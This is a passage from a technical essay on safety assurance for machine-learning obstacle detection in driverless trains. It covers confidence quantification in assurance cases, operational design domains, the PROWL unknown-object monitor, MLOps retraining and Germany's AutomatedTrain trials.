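The most thorough criticism comes from NASA. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques, all older than those above. For nine of them they found cases, mostly small variations on the inventors' own examples, in which the technique gives an implausible result. Three of these cases matter most here:

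- **Bad news disappears in the average.** An argument covers 21 hazards, and the technique rates the evidence for safety at 0.80. When the evidence for one hazard turns strongly negative, the rating falls only to 0.77, which still counts as acceptable.
- **The result depends on how engineers divide up the hazards.** If they describe nineteen of those hazards as a single one, the rating drops from 0.77 to 0.08, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed.
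- **A crucial doubt has almost no effect.** When confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject the first argument before anyone calculated a number, because one of its claims is plainly unsupported. This fairly defends the whole procedure, but not the arithmetic. They concede that one weak claim among many has little effect on the results of their own formulas. With equal weights, nineteen claims at 95 per cent and one at 5 per cent still average 90.5 per cent. Assessors therefore have to catch the problem in the earlier steps, which for a learned component involve the hardest judgements, such as whether the training data represent the railway well enough.

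They call the second example contrived, because engineers do not divide hazards arbitrarily and would adjust their confidence in each part. Their own formula provides a better answer, since it weights each claim by its share of the risk. Suppose two claims carry equal risk, with confidence of 95 and 50 per cent, which average 72.5 per cent. If engineers split the first into ten claims, each still at 95 per cent, and weight all eleven equally, the average rises to 90.9 per cent. If the ten claims together keep their original half of the risk, the average stays at 72.5 per cent.

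Their answer to the third example is convincing. They multiply the result by the confidence that the list is complete, so if that confidence is 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety can be at most 0.1 per cent.

The more basic objection remains that nobody has shown that such numbers mean anything in practice. In the papers on the twelve techniques, Graydon and Holloway found one experiment, with 31 students, and one survey, in which 13 of 21 safety experts expected a technique to give more accurate assessments. They suggest three tests for any such method: different people should get similar results from the same argument, different sound arguments for the same system should score alike, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. Railways would need a very long time to run the last test, because serious accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential.

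Graydon and Holloway also warn that people may trust a precise figure more than it deserves. Words can mislead too, and Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Herd and colleagues accept that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it calculates. Outside transport, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model cannot assist cyberattacks. It reports that quantifying confidence was difficult, but that the process can improve the safety case.

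One modest use of such numbers is to test how much a conclusion depends on a doubtful assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

where *P* is the confidence in the argument. In the Bremen calculation, the hazard rate is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour if the detectors' errors are independent, and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ if the three modules share 1 per cent of their misses. If these were the only two possibilities, an assessor would have to be at least 92 per cent confident of independence for the average to stay within 10⁻⁷. Nobody can justify a figure as exact as 92 per cent. But the formula shows that further improving the 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ would achieve nothing, and that the group should spend its effort on testing whether the detectors miss the same obstacles.

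## Keeping the argument valid after deployment

A confidence figure for a detector describes the detector as it was when tested. The safety case for a learned component can become false even if its code and parameters stay the same, because many of its claims are about the railway and the sensors, which can change. Conventional door-control software that was correct when tested stays correct until somebody changes it or the equipment around it.

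Replacing a windscreen can be enough to undermine the safety argument for a machine-learning component. *Umrüstung eines S-Bahn Elektrotriebzuges der BR 430 für das Förderprojekt AutomatedTrain* (Weinbeer, Lehnert and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a Stuttgart S-Bahn train that Deutsche Bahn has fitted with an obstacle detection system whose cameras sit behind the windscreen. Suppose a workshop replaces a cracked windscreen with one from another supplier that has a slightly greener tint. The new glass meets the rules for the driver's view, and the mechanic has no reason to consider its effect on a neural network, but every image now has colours that the training data did not contain. Camera position matters too. The project mounted the sensors on two different trains as similarly as it could, because software developed for one train becomes less likely to work with the other's data as the positions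 diverge.

Other changes happen beside the track. Bushes grow, the infrastructure manager installs a new type of equipment cabinet, or a supermarket opens nearby and shopping trolleys end up on the line. The Stuttgart train also needs a digital map to compare with the objects it detects. A new cabinet missing from the map could look like an obstacle. If the map still shows a cabinet that is no longer there, the system might dismiss a real obstacle in the same place.

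A change in operation can make a detector miss more obstacles even when the maker had allowed for every scene. If the operator adds night trains, a larger share of obstacles appears in the dark, and a detector that is worse at night misses more of them overall, as in the earlier day-and-night example.

### How a railway ODD is specified

Engineers should record such assumptions in the operational design domain (ODD). The main guide for railways is DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (DIN DKE SPEC 99004, 2025). It divides the possible conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The three uses it works through are obstacle detection, visual inspection of trains and remote driving.

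It also sets out a life cycle for the ODD. Phase 0 covers the life cycle as a whole, and the others follow the system from first idea to daily service:

| Phase | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Operational concept, system definition, risk analysis, system requirements |
| 5 | The ODD's attributes and its reduction |
| 6 | Software and hardware requirements |
| 7 | Design, with separate strategies for balancing the data, testing, operation, monitoring and deployment |
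| 8 and 9 | Validation and deployment |
| 10 | Operation and monitoring |

The early phases have nearly the same names as those of EN 50126, so a manufacturer can develop the ODD alongside the train. The manufacturer has to plan monitoring in phase 7, when there is still time to add a sensor or a data link, and the operator carries it out in phase 10.

According to DIN, the document does not describe the ODD of any particular route or explain how to assess one, and it sets no requirements for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area. It therefore gives makers of obstacle detectors a vocabulary and a sequence of tasks, but no criterion for deciding whether the result is good enough.

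It also carries less authority than a European standard. The project's business plan (DIN, 2024) lists Siemens, Deutsche Bahn, TÜV Rheinland and the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research among the consortium's members. The safe.trAIn project paid DIN's costs, and the consortium did not plan to publish a draft for public comment.

It is difficult to decide how detailed an operational design domain (ODD) should be. An instrument can measure "visibility of at least 600 metres", but "light fog" must be defined before a monitor can be programmed to check for it. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, criticises earlier definitions of the ODD concept for relying on unclear terms and proposes a mathematical one. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* reports that its researchers found no established way of documenting ODDs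 for safety engineering and no guidance on how detailed they should be.

A list of permitted conditions would also fail to reveal the increase in night-time obstacles. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes giving the conditions probabilities and letting them depend on one another, so that the presence of people or vehicles can depend on the weather, for example. A change in how often a condition occurs is then a change in the ODD, which engineers can look for. However, somebody has to estimate the probabilities, and the rarest conditions have the least data.

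### Is the ODD complete enough?

In *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) regard an inadequately defined operational design domain (ODD) as a major safety concern for the entire development, since the requirements, data and tests all build on it. Their approach covers both defining the ODD and maintaining it during development. The safety case then includes a claim, supported by evidence, that the ODD is sufficiently complete and consistent. They demonstrate the approach on a fully automated railway system.

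Consistency is easier to check than completeness. An ODD that allows 120 km/h with a visibility of 300 metres contradicts the requirement to stop before an obstacle, and a program can find such conflicts. Checking completeness means comparing a document with the world, which no one can finish doing. This is presumably why the claim is only for *sufficient* completeness.

Recordings can give the claim limited support. Suppose engineers examine 299 independent hours of operation and find that the ODD covers everything in them. By the same calculation as for obstacle encounters, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one hour in a hundred contains something the ODD leaves out. For a train that runs 5,000 hours a year, that allows up to 50 such hours annually. Some of the missing entries will therefore turn up only in service, and the train or its operator has to notice them.

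### PROWL: looking for what is not on the list

The safe.trAIn project's answer for unfamiliar objects was PROWL, which Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Finding Dino*. It needs no training on railway images. It relies on DINOv2, a general vision network that other researchers trained on 142 million pictures, and works as follows:

1. Experts list the kinds of object that belong in the ODD. For the railway test they chose six: train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole.
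2. For each kind, developers take a few examples with hand-marked outlines, typically 5 to 20. DINOv2 turns each example into a list of numbers, its prototype.
3. In service, DINOv2 does the same for every small patch of the camera image, and PROWL finds the prototype that each patch resembles most.
4. PROWL converts this best similarity *s* into an unfamiliarity score, *u* = 1 − (*s* − *s*_min) / (*s*_max − *s*_min), and marks the pixel as unknown if *u* exceeds 0.55.
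5. Optionally, a second general network, CutLER, draws outlines around whole objects. If most pixels inside an outline are unknown, the entire object counts as unknown.

The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of unknown pixels that PROWL found with the share of its reports that were right. A perfect score is 100 per cent.

| Test images | Pixels only | With object outlines |
|---|---|---|
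| Railway scenes with painted-in objects | 14.3% | 90.4% |
| Roads with large unusual objects | 54.7% | 85.3% |
| Roads with small obstacles in the lane | 11.2% | 53.3% |

The railway figure of 90.4 per cent should be read with caution. There were no public railway images with unexpected objects, so Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used an image generator to replace things in existing photographs. The result is therefore weak evidence of performance on a real trolley at 500 metres. The last row is probably a better guide, because those obstacles are real, small and in the vehicle's path. All three rows are scored by pixel, so finding one large object can make up for missing several small ones.

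PROWL makes errors in both directions. Without the outlines it marked vegetation and buildings as unknown, and with the outlines it still marked an ordinary car as unknown, because none of these was among the six kinds. In Zeller's examples it correctly reports a shopping cart as unknown, but also a signal box, which is a normal part of many railways but was not on the list. It also reports people as unknown when their pose hides their usual features, which is harmless if the train brakes for unknown objects anyway.

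The monitor is most likely to miss objects when they are small and far away or the image is dark. The main detector is also weakest in these conditions, so the two can fail together, like the Bremen channels. PROWL also cannot reveal that the detector has missed an ordinary person, because a person is on the list and raises no alarm.

If the minimum and maximum come from the same image, as seems likely, the formula in step 4 adds two weaknesses. First, suppose the most familiar patch has a similarity of 0.9, the least familiar 0.3 and a trolley 0.5. The trolley's score is 0.67, and PROWL reports it. If something even stranger, with a similarity of 0, appears in the image, the trolley's score falls to 0.44 and PROWL treats it as familiar. Second, if a scratched lens or a tinted windscreen lowers every similarity by the same amount, the scores do not change, so PROWL may miss the problem.

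Slow changes of that kind need a different monitor that compares many images over weeks. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider it feasible to detect when input data differ from the training data, using methods that range from statistical tests to uncertainty estimates. The safe.trAIn project had not yet applied any of these methods.

### What the train should do when the monitor fires

An alarm improves safety only if it leads to the right response, which depends on the type of alarm. The system should treat an unknown object in the space the train will occupy as an obstacle, but the same object ten metres to the side may only need to be logged. If visibility falls below the limit in the ODD, the train can slow to a speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see. A statistical drift alarm doesn't identify a specific hazard to brake for, so an engineer should look for the cause,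 and the whole fleet may need a speed limit until it is found.

Stopping the train at every alarm would be simple but disruptive. At ten images a second, a monitor that gives one false alarm per million images would stop a train every 28 hours of operation on average. The fleet of 100 trains in the earlier example would make 18,000 unnecessary stops a year. Stopping is also not always safe, for instance in a smoke-filled tunnel.

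The alarm must also come early enough for the train to stop. A train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs the alarm 556 metres before the object, a distance at which PROWL is likely to be weak. At 40 km/h, it needs only 62 metres. This is a strong reason to begin with slow movements in depots, where a short-range monitor may be enough.

After a GoA 4 train stops, someone who is not on board has to decide whether it may go on. Siemens is leading a follow-on project, RemODtrAIn, that combines AI obstacle detection in depots with remote control of an ICE 4 from a central operating station.

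### The safe MLOps process

The operator can sometimes remove the cause of an alarm by refitting the old windscreen or correcting the map. If the railway itself has changed, the maker may have to retrain the network. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes the process that the safe.trAIn partners designed for this. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the software industry's practice of joining development and operation in a loop, so that experience in service informs the next version. The safe.trAIn process adds an assessment between development and operation.

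Three life cycles are linked. System engineering has nine stages, from analysing the domain to operating the train. The data and learning cycle has four: preparing data, designing the model, training it and verifying it. Safety engineering has six, from hazard analysis through the safety case and independent assessment to monitoring in service. New situations found during monitoring are fed back to the start.

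Suppose the operator has fitted the greener windscreens to its whole fleet, the old type is no longer available, and a drift test has detected the change in the images. The table sets out the retraining in the stages that Zeller and colleagues describe, with a judgement about who has to do what.

| Step | What software can regenerate | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Statistics on when and on which trains the images changed | Recognising that the windscreen is responsible |
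| ODD and hazard analysis | A list of requirements and tests linked to the camera | Whether the new glass creates new hazards, such as reflections at night |
| Data | Checks for missing conditions and inconsistent labels | Whether the new recordings are representative |
| Training | The new network | Whether the old design is still suitable |
| Verification | Scores on all the stored test images | Which new test images to add, and whether the thresholds still make sense |
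| Simulation and hardware tests | Repeated runs of every scenario | Whether the simulated camera reproduces the new tint |
| Field test | Logs of what the network reported | Whether the runs were varied enough, and when the network may control the train |
| Safety case | New results at the ends of the argument tree | Whether they still support the claims above them |

The independent assessor examines the new safety case only after that, and carries out a new assessment even if most of the documents are old.

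Much of the second column already existed in safe.trAIn, at least as a design. Zeller describes a pipeline that detects a change, fetches the data, trains the network, evaluates and verifies it, and publishes it as a package. A second pipeline installs the software in the virtual test field, runs the tests and cleans up afterwards.

The field test has two stages. In shadow mode, the new network runs on the train without controlling anything. In operative mode, it can drive and brake the train. No pipeline can shorten these stages much, because the train has to run in real weather.

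Zeller and colleagues acknowledge that they had not worked out how a safety case could adapt automatically when the ODD or the data change, or how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system. They think safety analysis is hardly possible without human experts. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who cite this process, want infrastructure that continuously validates an AI system in production "without a human intervention". That may be achievable for the second column of the table, but most of the questions on which the detector's safety depends are in the third.

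#### Passing the same test ten times

Easy retraining also creates a statistical problem. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the earlier test, which requires detecting 299 obstacles without a miss. If the pipeline produces ten such networks and the maker releases one that passes, the chance of releasing a network with that miss rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, assuming their results are independent.

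Networks retrained from the same data are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. But the developers also learn from each failure, so the old test images become less like unseen ones with each attempt. A manufacturer that retrains often therefore needs either new test obstacles as well as new training data, or a stricter limit for each attempt. It should also check which obstacles the old network detected and the new one misses, since the total can improve even when the network gets worse at detecting something important.

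### From yearly updates to frequent ones

Railways normally go several months or years between updates to safety-related software because reassessment takes so long. Zeller and colleagues expect learned components to need more frequent changes because of anomalies in service, changes in the surroundings, and new legal requirements such as an additional mandatory test.

Slow updates give rare faults time to appear before the next version replaces the old one, and they leave investigators with few versions to reproduce when answering the French authority's questions. But if an assumption turns out to be false and retraining and reassessment take nine months, the operator has to decide what to do with its trains in the meantime. The obvious measure is to shrink the ODD at once, for example by putting drivers back on the trains with the new windscreens, and to enlarge it again when the new evidence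 is ready. A maker could include such restrictions in the original safety case so that the operator does not have to invent them in a hurry.

How much reassessment retraining triggers will depend on EU Regulation 402/2013, which requires a railway company to judge whether a safety-relevant change is "significant". The criteria include the consequences of a failure, the degree of innovation, the complexity of the change and how well it can be monitored. For example, Weinbeer and colleagues report that an independent company examined 50 points for the conversion of the Stuttgart train. Many were relevant to safety, but none was significant.

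The detection system on that train cannot act on the controls, which must have helped. A retrained network that controls the brakes would do much worse on the criteria of consequences and innovation. Frequent updates would be impractical if every retraining counted as significant, but if none did, small changes could add up to a network very different from the one the assessor approved. A sensible rule would compare each new version with the last fully assessed one, as well as with its predecessor.

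### AutomatedTrain

The most recent German project has taken some of these ideas onto the track. AutomatedTrain ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with nine partners, including Deutsche Bahn and Siemens Mobility, and about 42 million euros from the federal government. Its aim was to move empty trains between the depot and the first station without a driver. The partners equipped two trains with nearly identical hardware but different software, and the two did very different things:

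| | Siemens Mireo | Class 430, Stuttgart S-Bahn |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre and a site in Berlin-Spandau | Public line between Esslingen and Kirchheim |
| Who drove | The automatic system, at up to 40 km/h | A qualified train driver |
| Role of obstacle detection | Could sound the horn and brake | Ran in the background |
| Supervision | A safety driver on board, in a protected environment | Normal operating rules |

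The details of the Mireo runs come from Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the partners' handbook for the InnoTrans trade fair. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) states that the Stuttgart train is not authorised for driverless operation on the national network.

The partners presented the Mireo in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). Marc Ludwig, Siemens' head of rail infrastructure, concludes in the company's own *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* that "fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible". Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) reports a first fully automated, driverless run in an open rail system.

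"Open" may simply mean a conventional railway rather than a metro with its own sealed tracks. But the handbook lists a protected environment and a safety driver among the conditions of the test, so a person was there to catch mistakes while the train carried out GoA 4 functions. The test was also not quite a first. Claij (2026), in *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*, reports that the manufacturer CAF and the Dutch railway NS ran a train from a yard to Groningen station in a similar trial in 2023.

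#### What the runs contribute to a safety case

The Mireo runs show that the sensors, map, positioning and brakes work together, and that a detected obstacle can lead to a stop. Siemens also says that its control platform, AVVO, puts the train into a safe state after any malfunction. That claim concerns conventional faults, which can be assessed under the existing standards. A network that wrongly reports a clear track with high confidence has not malfunctioned in this sense, so nothing would trigger the safe state.

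The runs provide little evidence for the claim that the detector misses fewer than one obstacle in a hundred, because the partners' announcements give no number of encounters and no rate of misses or false alarms. The independent assessor TÜV Süd examined the architecture and requirements, and the project followed phases 1 to 5 of EN 50126. Design, integration and validation come after those phases, so the assessment did not cover how well the trained networks perform.

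The less publicised Stuttgart runs may prove more useful. A test module on the train determines when it would have sounded the horn or braked, but does neither. Comparing its decisions with the driver's shows how often the system would have stopped unnecessarily on a real line. The same runs can't measure how often it would miss an obstacle, because real obstacles are too rare.

Engineers can also use the images from 2026 as a baseline for detecting drift in later ones. However, the train moved to the Stuttgart area in mid-February and the project ended in September, so its recordings from the line cover at most seven and a half months. They don't include late autumn, when wet leaves, low sun and early darkness occur together.
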